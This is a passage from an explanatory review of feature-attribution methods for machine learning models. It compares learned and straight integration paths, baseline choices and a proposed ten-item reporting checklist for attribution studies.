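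They justify this choice mainly on the grounds that the path doesn't depend on the model being explained. They describe the choice as a well-defined principle but do not claim that it is always the best one. It replaces an arbitrary decision about black or blurred images with decisions about the random images and how to measure movement. Users may also have little interest in why a photograph gets a higher score than the noise it was traced back to.

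In their tests, straightening the learned paths made attributions more consistent when the training was repeated, raising the average correlation between feature rankings from 0.66 to 0.88. They also deleted the pixels with the highest attributions from small photographs and measured the remaining score, where lower is better. It averaged 0.46 for their method, compared with 0.67 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.44 for another method that uses generated paths, but the scores varied so much between images that these differences are hard to interpret. On photographs of faces, all three methods scored between 0.17 and 0.19.

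In another comparison, they gave integrated gradients the same baseline images and found that the straight and curved paths produced similar results. The choice of baseline may therefore matter more here than the shape of the path.

### Reporting the choices

Sarpong and Commey are less ambitious and ask authors to report such choices. They write in their survey, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method," and group the assumptions under five headings: the value function, the reference input, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing contributions back through a network. They propose a ten-item checklist for any study that uses attributions.

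Sarpong and Commey accept that different baselines give different attributions, each correct for its own comparison. They consider this a fault only if the researcher hides the choice of baseline or presents the attribution as the only correct one.

A report of this kind would expose a bank that picks a baseline with the applicant's own age so that age gets an attribution of zero, but the applicant could not learn from it which baseline the bank should have used. Zhang and colleagues at least give a reason for choosing their path, and others can dispute that reason, whereas an author can complete a checklist without giving any reasons.

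The five headings also reflect a time when most authors kept the inherited axioms. They omit the weights that separate the Shapley value from the Banzhaf value, and the choice of $p$ in the rules of Li and colleagues. Either can change which feature ranks first, so a researcher who gives up an axiom should report what replaced it.
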